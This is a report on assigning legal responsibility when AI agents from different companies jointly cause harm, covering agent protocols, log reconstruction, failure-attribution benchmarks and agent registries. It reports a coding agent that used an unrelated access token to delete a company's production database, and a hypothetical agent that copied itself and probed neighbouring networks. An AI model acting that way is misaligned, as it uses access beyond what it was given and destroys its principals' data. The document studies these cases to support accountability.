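# Assigning responsibility when AI agents from different companies cause harm together

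## How agents from different companies come to cause harm together

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as calling tools, buying goods, booking appointments, changing a machine's settings or instructing other agents. Many companies now sell agents, and one company's agent can pass work to another's without anyone having arranged for them to work together. If the agents together injure a person or cost a business money, a judge, insurer or regulator has to decide who pays. Courts have long divided losses among several firms, but this is harder when software chose which firms would work together, and harder still when every agent did what its company built it to do.

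### The companies behind one agent

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model turns its output into actions and returns the results to it. Other software gives it access to particular tools and services, or to a memory.

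Those pieces often come from different firms. The model developer trains the underlying model. The builder develops the agent, often using a model licensed from a model developer, and offers it to others. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes. The user is whoever gives the agent a particular instruction, and in a small business may also be the deployer. A platform hosts the agents, or runs the marketplace or cloud service in which they act. One firm can hold several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops the Claude models and also builds Claude Code, a coding agent.

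In April 2026, a coding agent mistakenly deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent came from the company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, it hit a credential problem, found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the database. Four companies thus had some connection to one agent's mistake. Even for a single agent, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, US law does not clearly settle whether the model's developer or the business that put the agent to work is responsible for the harm. Part of the reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries,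 is that harms are difficult to trace to a specific design choice, especially when companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk.

### How an agent picks its partners

A coordinating agent splits a task and chooses other agents to carry out the parts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. The coordinating agent has one agent search for market news and company filings, a second extract revenue and income from the filings, and a third run code on those figures to find trends. It then writes up the result. A handoff is any point where one agent passes an instruction, a result or control to another.

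If one firm runs all four agents, its staff probably chose the combination in advance. In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan considers a case where the agents come from different firms and the coordinating agent selects them while the task is running. No person chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

Agents from different companies need a shared protocol to delegate work to each other. A prominent one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how it works. Each agent publishes a card, a small file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's identity, skills, address and login method. A coordinating agent reads the skills on the card when it decides where to send work, and Ghumare remarks that the examples listed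 there are closer to product copy than to documentation. The coordinating agent's request usually opens a task with its own identifier, which moves through states such as submitted, working, completed or rejected, and the receiving agent returns the finished output at the end. To do the work it receives over A2A, an agent will often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how agents use tools and data sources.

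A2A assumes that the agent at the other end is opaque. The coordinating agent sees none of its tools, memory or internal plan, and does not learn which model it runs on. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this among its goals: agents should be able to work together without access to each other's internals. Companies have good commercial reasons to want that. The cost is that an assumption which a builder never thought to write on the card stays invisible to everyone else in the chain. (The card can also name a provider, though tying that name to a company that can answer in court is a separate problem.)

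It is hard to say how much of this already happens between companies. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports production use by enterprises within the protocol's first year. But Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found that as of mid-2026 multi-agent coordination by design "is rare". They had yet to see organisations deliberately connect agents across business functions through explicit protocols. Both accounts can be true, since endorsing a standard is easy for a company. The consultations are probably the better guide to ordinary practice, although they covered only a selection of firms. Reid and colleagues also found that consumers' own agents are starting to appear as customers of companies' services, without anyone having designed this.

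### One task or one market

When a coordinating agent brings other agents together for one task, they form a chain. A deployer is at the top, work passes down from agent to agent, and some agreement, even if only a page of online terms, probably covers many of the handoffs. Agents that meet in a market have no such chain or agreements. They belong to strangers and affect one another by acting on the same prices, queues or stocks. Tomašev and colleagues compare the first kind of group to a corporation, which acts as a unit, and the second to a financial market, where everyone follows their own incentives.

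Agents in a composed task are supposed to pursue the same goal, but *Worse Together* (2026) points out that when each user has a separate agent, the agents may represent people with competing goals. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article, considers an agent that has picked up its strategies from thousands of other agents, each with its own developer and user, on an open platform for AI-to-AI interaction. If that agent does harm, its conduct may not trace back to any single person's choices.

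A victim of harm caused by a chain of agents can start from a deployer and follow the handoffs, provided the companies kept logs of them. This is much harder in a market, where the victim may have only the harmful outcome and a large number of participants to go on.

### Faults, clashing conventions and aggregate effects

Sometimes the harm comes from a fault in one agent, though the chain of agents may hide which one. For example, an agent might report electricity prices in the wrong unit, and every agent downstream might act correctly on the wrong number. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a cascading failure, in which one agent's error spreads through the connected agents and grows.

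In other cases, two agents follow conventions that are each reasonable but conflict with each other. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes failures caused by several agents, "each acting reasonably given its information".

Many sound decisions can also add up to harm. If a thousand heating agents all move their load to the same cheap hour, each saves money for its own building and no two of them conflict, but together they could overload the local grid. This is more likely when the agents are copies of one design, because they respond alike. Reid and colleagues warn of correlated failures among agents that share a specification. Clashing conventions and aggregate effects both produce emergent harm, meaning harm that arises from the interaction of agents that all followed their specifications.

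The best-known clash of conventions is much older than today's agents and involved two very simple programs. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, published in April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, that each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. The cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

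Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons, but his guesses are sensible. The seller profnath presumably had the book and wanted to price it slightly below everyone else. The seller bordeebook perhaps had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy the book from someone else, so it needed to charge more than profnath did.

Neither rule does anything alarming against a fixed price. Against each other they form a loop. One full round multiplies bordeebook's price by

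0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

so the price rises by almost 27% a round and doubles about every three rounds. After *n* rounds it stands at 1.2684ⁿ times where it began. Eisen's own figures fit. Early on he recorded a price of $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds at this rate give about $23.7 million. The peak he reported, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is again 1.270589 times as much.

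With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup above about 0.17% would have brought the product of the two multipliers over 1 and made the price climb without limit, though a smaller markup would have made it climb more slowly. Nobody could have found the problem by testing one program against a fixed price.

As Eisen noted, neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced, which could be considered a fault in both. But a price ceiling matters much less to a seller whose competitors set their prices by hand. Whether omitting one is a fault depends on what a builder should expect of other people's software, and so does much of the legal argument.

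### The heating case

This case and its figures are invented. A landlord hires a heating agent from company A to run the boiler in a building with flats and a café. This coordinating agent selects two other agents without asking the landlord: a tariff agent from company B, which reports energy prices, and a maintenance agent from company C, which looks after the boiler. The events below happen on one winter day.

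1. B's agent signals a high energy price.
2. A's agent lowers the heat to save money, and stays within its limits.
3. C's agent reads the low load as the sign of an idle boiler and takes the boiler out for service.
4. A's agent calls for heat again, but the boiler is out for service and its controls refuse the restart.

The building goes cold. A tenant is injured, with a loss of $900,000. The café loses $300,000 of trade, though its property is undamaged. The losses total $1.2 million.

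All three agents met their specifications, and each step was necessary for the harm. Without the price signal, A's agent would have kept the heat up, and C's agent would have registered the boiler as in use. If C's agent had left the boiler alone, the boiler would have restarted when A's agent called for it. The harm occurred because A's agent treated a low load as money saved, while C's agent treated it as a sign that nobody needed the boiler. The landlord picked A, but no person picked B or C.

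If the tenant and the café sue, they will mostly rely on tort law, which lets people claim against those responsible for a wrongful harm even if they have no contract with them. They can win damages, which are meant to put them, as far as money can, in the position they would have been in without the harm. Under negligence, a company is liable if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show a lack of care. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that US courts usually apply strict liability to defective products and negligence to services, and that software resembles both. The claimant has to show that their case is more likely than not to be true. The café's negligence claim is harder to win because courts are often reluctant to award damages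 for a purely financial loss.

### Documented cases

Nobody appears to have published a count of real harms that agents from different companies caused together. The closest source is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which lists 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. In 184 of them, a real party suffered a consequence. Agents can cause damage without anyone attacking them, since 92 records involved no attacker and 87 of those did real harm. "Multi-agent system" is one of the registry's twelve labels for where an event occurred in a system, but Kumar and colleagues do not report how many records carry it, and they give no figure for agents from different companies. They also warn that their numbers reflect who publishes and cannot serve as rates. A harm spread over three companies, none of which saw the whole chain,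 seems especially likely to go unreported or be recorded as one company's failure.

Another large collection, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), deliberately leaves out failures between agents. It narrows 3,754 records from two public databases to 695 incidents, all of them failures between agents and people. *Worse Together* names two cases in which groups of agents caused serious harm, one at the AI company Hugging Face and one in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. But it treats them as cases where the agents shared a goal, which makes them poor models for conflicts between unrelated agents. The Hugging Face incident may still produce some law. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about it, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

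No court seems to have ruled on a harm like the one in the heating case. The legal literature works with simpler facts. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, resolves four cases based on real incidents, each concerning an agent and its own user. The existing judgments concern one company's system. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*, they are "above all an expression of Google's business activities". That reasoning works when one company produced the whole output, but it would not settle which company's business activities the cold building was an expression of. The pending American lawsuits that Axios lists are no closer to the heating case, since they include a dozen against OpenAI over ChatGPT and claims by patients against health insurers that used AI to deny care.

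## Reconstructing what happened from the companies' logs

The tenant and the café know only that the building went cold. A's log shows a failed call for heat, B's shows a price being sent, and C's shows a boiler taken offline for servicing because it looked idle. Each log on its own shows an agent doing its job, so someone has to combine the three companies' separate records to see how the harm happened.

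Investigators need a trace, the ordered record of a run with each agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings. When one company runs every agent, it may already have one. When several companies are involved, Reid and colleagues warn of a "broken attribution chain", in which each organisation logs its own agents but nobody can join the records where those agents interact. Even a single organisation often can't trace all its agents' actions to a human sponsor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could do so in all their environments. Every call in a chain can carry a valid login even when no record links the calls to the person who authorised the task.

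### Building one trace from several logs

The investigator first has to stop the records from disappearing. Companies delete logs on a schedule and replace models and prompts without much ceremony. A request to preserve records should therefore cover the version of each model, the agents' standing instructions and limits, anything in their memory, and the boiler controller's own log. It helps to take a hash of every file at once. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits them. (A court can order a reluctant company to disclose its records, which matters most when the victim has to prove fault.)

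Next come the clocks. Suppose that C's clock runs ten minutes slow. C's agent took the boiler out of service at 14:05, five minutes after A's agent sent it a low reading, but C's log puts this at 13:55. Anyone who merged the logs by time stamp would conclude that C's agent acted before it received the reading. The messages themselves allow a correction. Let A's agent send at *t*₁ and receive the reply at *t*₄, both by A's clock, while C's agent receives at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃ by C's clock. The standard estimate of how far C's clock is ahead of A's is

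((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2

If the four times are 14:00:00, 13:50:01, 13:50:03 and 14:00:04, the two differences are −599 and −601 seconds. Their average is −600 seconds, so C's clock is ten minutes slow. The two messages spent a total of two seconds in transit, so the estimate is off by at most one second.

Identifiers need the same treatment, because one job may appear as 7731 in A's log and M-204 in C's. An A2A task has an identifier that both sides see, which links their records of a single handoff. But A's exchanges with B and C are separate tasks. To connect them, the logs must include one identifier for the whole job, passed down at every handoff, and a pointer from each task to the task that called it. The sample audit record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains both.

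The investigator can then join the logs, matching each message that one company recorded as sent with the message that the next company recorded as received. If the two texts differ, either the message changed in transit or somebody changed a log. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) presents a method based on such messages. A verifier uses a preserved bundle of evidence to check who wrote a message, whether the recipient acknowledged it, and whether entries have only been added to the log, never changed or removed. The method does not try to recover each agent's state, but it covers facts that companies in a dispute may well disagree about first.

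### A record for one handoff

The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the time, the calling and receiving agents, the task and skill, the permissions used, the duration, the outcome and any error code. For the handoff from A's agent to C's, it would show a valid request that ended in "completed" with no error. That record would be accurate but nearly useless, because it omits what one agent told the other. The trace format in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds each agent's complete input, its output, the raw tool logs and the agents' settings. Srinivasan also wants the record to name the company that built each agent.

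Suppose that A's agent sends C's agent an hourly boiler reading as part of the maintenance job. A usable record of the 14:00 handoff might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job and task | Job H-118; C's task M-204, called from A's task 7731 |
| Time | Sent 14:00:00 (A's clock); received 13:50:01 (C's clock), corrected to 14:00:01 |
| Calling agent | Heating agent, version 3.2, built by A, deployed by the landlord |
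| Receiving agent | Maintenance agent, version 1.9, built by C |
| Models and settings | Model version, standing instructions and limits of each agent |
| Permissions used | Read boiler data; schedule service |
| Message | "Boiler load 6%. No faults." |
| Other input to C's agent | Service due; treat a load under 10% as idle |
| Action | Take boiler out for service; controller accepted at 14:05 (corrected) |
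| Outcome | Completed, no error |
| Signatures | A's on the message sent; C's on the message received and the action |

The message included the load but not the reason for it. A's agent had lowered the heat because of the price, but C's agent could not have learned this from its input. Someone who saw only the outputs would find a maintenance agent servicing a boiler for no apparent reason, and would probably suspect a fault in C's product.

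### Replaying the run with one step changed

With a complete trace, an investigator can test what would have happened if one step had gone differently. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a simulated back office where agents issue refunds and correct stock records. Their software restores the exact state before a chosen step, substitutes one action, and lets the same agent continue five times. It then does all this again with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is

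causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

The placebo, which restarts a failed run without changing anything, matters because agents often recover by luck. When Canale and Soulis did this from a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

In the heating case, success means a warm building. The harm required all three agents' steps, so changing any one step scores 100 points, provided the agents behave the same way each time. Replay would confirm that the harm depended on each step, but it would give a court no reason to single out one of them.

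The investigator also has to decide what to change. They could tell C's agent why the load was low and leave the boiler as it was, which tests the effect of the message. Or they could stop A's agent from lowering the heat, which tests the effect of everything that followed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead reruns the agent's choice at the step in question many times to see how the spread of outcomes shifts. The method has so far been validated only on synthetic examples.

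A replay is of little use if it doesn't reproduce the original event. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state from copies with identical hashes. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the copies left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every replay matched the original run.

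An expert who gets the same result from five replays has not shown that it matches what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who relies on a replay to first report how often an unedited replay agrees with the original. Comparing only the end results would not be enough, because in their test the final grade was the same in every state, even where the steps differed.

The practical obstacles are even larger in the heating case. A2A hides each agent's internals, so only the three builders could supply working copies, and one of them may have retired the model it used that winter. Exact replay may be impossible for a model that runs on its developer's servers. The replay would also need simulations of the boiler and the building, and the companies would argue about those.

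### How often a trace leads to the right agent

Researchers have measured how well people and models can identify the cause of a failure from logs, mostly to help developers fix their systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the starting point, the Who&When benchmark, built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. The best automated methods identified the agent with 53.5% accuracy and the step with only 14.2%.

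Who&When's logs record the agents' outputs but omit most of their inputs. TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, records both for 220 failed runs of three systems. A model that could search the full trace identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of runs and the step at fault in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the metadata describing the agents' settings and the system's design, accuracy fell to about 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. The inputs mattered more than the metadata for finding the step. Letting the model test its hypotheses by replay raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

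The model in these tests also had the correct answer to the failed task. A lawsuit over the heating would be fairly similar, since everyone agrees that the building should have been warm. But in one of the three systems, Magentic-One, the model identified the faulty step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of the run and only 8% of the time when it was in the first third. This matters in the heating case because the price signal and the lowered heat both came well before anyone was cold.

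Later methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) follows how an error spreads from step to step, and reaches 32.8% and 50.0% step accuracy on the two parts of Who&When. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) concentrates on handoffs. It checks whether the receiving agent faithfully used the information it received, to try to separate an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. The paper tests this method against seven others on 1,228 failed runs. The table compares it with the simplest of these, in which a model reads the whole log at once.

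| Runs | Kind of failure | Whole log at once: agent / step | BLADE: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted (Magentic-One) | Natural | 50.0% / 24.1% | 58.6% / 31.0% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | Natural | 64.3% / 50.0% | 66.7% / 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 80.4% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 59.9% / 52.6% | 59.2% / 56.6% |
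| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 46.9% / 54.3% | 65.4% / 65.4% |
| Average of the five | | 60.3% / 52.0% | 66.8% / 57.6% |

The first and third rows both use Magentic-One. BLADE found the step in 31.0% of the natural failures and in 80.9% of those where researchers had planted an error. Run length explains part of the gap, because accuracy on the planted failures fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. Even so, planted errors are apparently much easier to find than natural ones.

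All these scores assume that the experts' label is right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that asked three experts to mark every failing step in 289 logs, without requiring them to agree afterwards. Pairs of experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% by only one. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks understated models' ability by counting reasonable answers as errors.

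They trace the disagreement to different views of how the agents should have done the task. For instance, one analyst expects a web search first, while another is happy for the agents to start with code. A court would recognise this kind of disagreement. The experts agree about what happened but differ about what a competent agent would have done, which is as much a legal question as a technical one.

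More capable models have not removed the problem. Canale and Soulis gave 62 failed runs to 13 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Two models chose the same step in a run 62% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Luna the same runs a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Majority opinion was also a weak guide. GPT-6 Astra picked the most popular step more often than any other model, but ranked eighth when the researchers used replay to test whether the models' corrections worked. A litigant who relies on one such analysis should expect the other side to rerun it and identify a different culprit.

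### One culprit by definition

Who&When defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If there are several, the earliest counts. This definition is reasonable for a developer who needs to know what to fix first, but it fits the heating case badly because the price that B's agent reported was correct, so there is no mistake to correct. If the definition instead covered any action whose replacement would have kept the building warm, all three agents' actions would qualify, and B's correct price report would be the decisive error because it came first.

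TraceElephant's rule gives a different answer. It assigns blame at the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, which was probably when C's agent took the boiler out of service. The rule makes an exception if an agent misses another agent's error that it was explicitly responsible for catching, in which case the agent that missed the error gets the blame. If the landlord's terms with A made the coordinating agent responsible for supervising the others, responsibility might move to A. The same trace can thus point to B, C or A, depending on a rule that the benchmark's designers wrote before they looked at any run. This exception depends on a view about who owes a duty to whom, which a court would decide under its own law.

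These benchmarks therefore exclude emergent harm, because every run in them has an agent that somebody has marked as responsible. The 65.9% figure is an average over those runs, so it cannot give the probability that A, B or C was at fault in a case where perhaps nobody was. Even though it is above 50%, it does not show that the "more likely than not" standard is met.

The same caution applies to a much more impressive number. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) simulated up to 100 agents sharing a resource or contributing to a common pot, and turned some of them into saboteurs partway through. When 10% of the agents were saboteurs, the system's top suspect was the right kind of agent with an accuracy of 0.97, counting only the runs in which the system produced a score. The simulation had fixed rules about what counted as a violation, and agents that broke them on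 purpose. The simulated agents can also drift into bad collective behaviour without a saboteur, but then there is no planted culprit to find and the accuracy figure doesn't apply.

A court should probably use a trace to determine the sequence of events and the information each agent had, since these facts can be established from good records. An automated verdict about which agent caused the failure deserves far less weight.

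### Duties and proposals to keep logs

The benchmarks at least show which records are worth keeping, and the agents' inputs come first. Current rules only partly ensure that companies keep them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider (roughly what this report calls the builder) to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 gives the deployer a similar duty. The Act originally applied these duties to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027 and sets 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and machinery.

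These duties would not help the tenant much. The Act's list includes safety components in the supply of heating, but an agent that schedules one building's boiler to save money is probably outside it. Six months is short for an injury claim, which people often bring a year or more after the event. The duties also apply to each system separately, and Article 12 does not require two companies to use a common identifier or to record both ends of a handoff.

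Technical standards could fill some of the gaps. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging that sets out common requirements and a model for the information in a log. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has published conventions that give standard names to agents, models and tool calls. Its tracing system can also pass one identifier from service to service. These features would make logs much easier to join. However, the conventions leave out full prompts and outputs by default, so companies that accept the default would lose much of what Chen and colleagues found most useful for locating a failure.

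According to Srinivasan, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, was the first government framework specifically for agents. It asks organisations to monitor their agents after deployment, but it is voluntary. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff between agents. Each entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Without such logs, she argues, a court has no evidence for dividing fault. Her list fits the heating case well, because the record of instructions would include the bare message about a 6% load.

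### Cost, secrecy and tampering

Analysing a trace costs little compared with a loss of $1.2 million. Guo and colleagues put the model cost of running BLADE on all 1,228 runs at about $1.90, and an expert in the study by In and colleagues needed about half an hour for one of the longer logs. The larger expenses are keeping full inputs for every run, when almost none will ever lead to a claim, and getting companies that have never dealt with each other to use the same format.

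Full inputs are also the most sensitive part of the record. Hourly heating data can reveal when tenants are at home, and an agent's instructions may be a trade secret. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a compromise in which the receiving organisation keeps a signed log that it can only add to. Each entry records the requesting agent, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's input. An outsider can therefore check the record without seeing the sensitive text.

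A hash can prove that a text is unaltered only if somebody still has the text. If C deletes the message and keeps the hash, the court can learn that a message existed but not what it said. A hash can also reveal a message that has few possible values, such as "load 6%", because anyone could hash them all and look for a match. The sender should therefore add random data before hashing. It might work for the companies to share hashes and identifiers immediately, keep the full text themselves for several years, and release it after a harm to an expert bound by confidentiality.

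Signatures and append-only logs make it hard to rewrite a record later, but they do not stop a company from writing a false entry or leaving one out. Reid and colleagues note that a signature shows that a company committed itself to a record, but cannot show that the recorded action took place. It is safer if both sides of a handoff sign. If a message were missing from C's log, C would then have to explain why A holds a signed copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) addresses disputes in which one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's and the two organisations disagree about who authorised the harmful action. It calls for a record that a neutral third party can verify without trusting either organisation.

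### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American regulators have already tried to build one record across thousands of competing firms. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in share value. Reid and colleagues note that algorithmic trading was among the suspected contributors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the US futures regulator took almost five months to publish an account of the crash, partly because no single record showed orders across all the markets.

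In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to create a Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks every order in the market from the customer through each broker and exchange to the final trade. Firms keep their own order numbers, and every day a central system matches these numbers to link the records at each handoff into one chain. Brokers generally have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time.

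The SEC approved the detailed plan in November 2016, the first contractor lost the job in early 2019, and brokers began reporting only in June 2020, ten years after the crash. In 2016 the SEC had estimated that the central system would cost between $36.5 million and $55 million a year to run, but by 2024 the system's annual budget was close to $250 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how exchanges and brokers should split the cost. Privacy was also a problem, and in February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers.

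The regulators had advantages that nobody has with AI agents. The firms were all registered, the SEC had power over them, and a trading order has a few standard fields such as price and quantity. Agents exchange free text, and their builders may be anywhere. A central store of everything agents tell each other would probably cost more and take longer to build. The lighter design that Reid and colleagues describe seems more realistic. In it, each company keeps and signs its own segment of the record, and a shared identity system lets an investigator join the segments when something goes wrong.

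That should be enough for a chain like the one in the heating case. It would not help much with the thousand heating agents that all move their load to the same cheap hour, because they pass nothing to one another and so leave no handoffs to join. The flash crash was closer to this second kind of harm. Somebody has to watch the whole population of agents at once to detect such harm, as Reid and colleagues recommend for shared marketplaces, and that brings back much of the burden of a central record.

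## Tracing each agent to a company: identity and registries

The record of the 14:00 handoff lists C as the builder of the maintenance agent. That name would probably come from the card the agent publishes about itself, and perhaps nobody has checked it. The tenant can't sue an agent, so someone has to find the company or person behind the name and show that the agent was working for them that day.

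Ordinary business practice makes this difficult. C might sell its agent through a maintenance firm that renames it, and run it on rented servers, so the network address in A's log would lead to a cloud provider. C might also run thousands of copies and shut down the one that dealt with the boiler as soon as the job ended. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that agents can lack memory between sessions, which leaves nothing lasting for an identity to attach to. They distinguish four meanings of an agent's identity, and an investigator would learn something different from each.

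| Kind of identity | For the maintenance agent | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model it runs on | The model developer, whose model may power thousands of other agents |
| Agent | Version 1.9, with its instructions and tools | A set-up that C can change at any time |
| Workload | One running copy on a rented server | The process that sent the message, and perhaps whoever rents the server |
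| Delegated authority | Permission to read boiler data and schedule service | Whoever gave the permission |

The last row looks the most useful because a permission leads back to someone with legal standing. In the heating case, that is the landlord, on whose behalf A's agent gave C's agent access to the boiler. But the tenant also needs to know who supplied C's agent.

Many organisations don't keep these identities apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings that give software access to a service. If ten of C's agents share one key, the key can still be traced to C. The problem is worse if a contractor's agent uses its client's key, because the log then points to the client rather than the contractor.

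### Thin and thick identification

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use the term "thin identification" for tying an AI's act to a human principal. In their example, set in 2030, the owner of a home network lets a Claude agent speed up the internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to probe nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI reports that the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. According to the logs, one of the routings came from an agent named "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". Nobody claims that agent, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

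The name points to Anthropic, but Arbel and colleagues think a mistake or misuse by some user is more likely. They also expect people who deploy agents to hide their involvement, because they risk liability and so have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Starting a new copy of an agent is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

Thick identification means picking out individual agents, each with a stable and coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, penalties will never deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as either of them gets her way, a court has to penalise both. Copies of an AI system could be related in either way, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

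Their answer to both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would carry a digital signature traceable to the A-corp and then to its owners, which would provide thin identification. They expect thick identification to emerge by itself, because the agents in charge of an A-corp need its money and computing power to pursue their goals and so have reason to share control only with agents that share those goals. A-corps that give control to agents with other goals should eventually run out of money.

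The part about thick identification is speculative because it depends on agents managing money prudently and responding to the threat of damages. The evidence Arbel and colleagues offer for this is an online simulation. They also concede that an owner whose goals differ from the agents' might take out all the assets and wind up the A-corp. The tenant doesn't need thick identification in any case, because damages have to come from a defendant who can pay, and one copy of C's agent has no money.

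A-corps could even leave the tenant worse off, because Arbel and colleagues would give the owners limited liability by default. If C had put its maintenance agent in an A-corp with $50,000 of assets, the victims could collect at most $50,000 of their $1.2 million from the A-corp. To get more, they would have to persuade a court that C itself was liable, for example because it had given the A-corp too little capital.

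### How a registry would work

An agent registry is a directory that links an agent's identifier to a legally answerable person or company. A-corps depend on such a registry, but it could list ordinary companies just as well. If C registered its maintenance agent under a scheme like the one Arbel and colleagues describe, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. C applies before it offers the agent to anyone. It gives its legal name, its company number and an address where it accepts legal papers. The registrar checks these against the official companies register, as a bank does with a new business customer.
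2. C creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the registrar. Only the private key can produce C's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.
3. The registrar opens an entry under an identifier, say AG-5521. The entry holds the public key, the owner, the start date and any limits on what the agent may do. Arbel and colleagues prefer a string of letters and digits because people easily confuse ordinary names.
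4. C signs a token for each working copy of the agent. The token for copy 07 might allow it to read boiler data and schedule service until midnight.
5. A's agent checks the token before it hands over the job. It looks up AG-5521 and uses the public key to confirm that C signed the token. It also confirms that the message came from copy 07, that the job is within the token's limits, and that the token and C's key are still valid. If any check fails, it refuses to deal.
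6. C revokes the token if copy 07 misbehaves, or the main key if someone steals it. Every later check then fails.

The technology already exists. Web browsers check website certificates billions of times a day, and Arbel and colleagues model their registry on that system.

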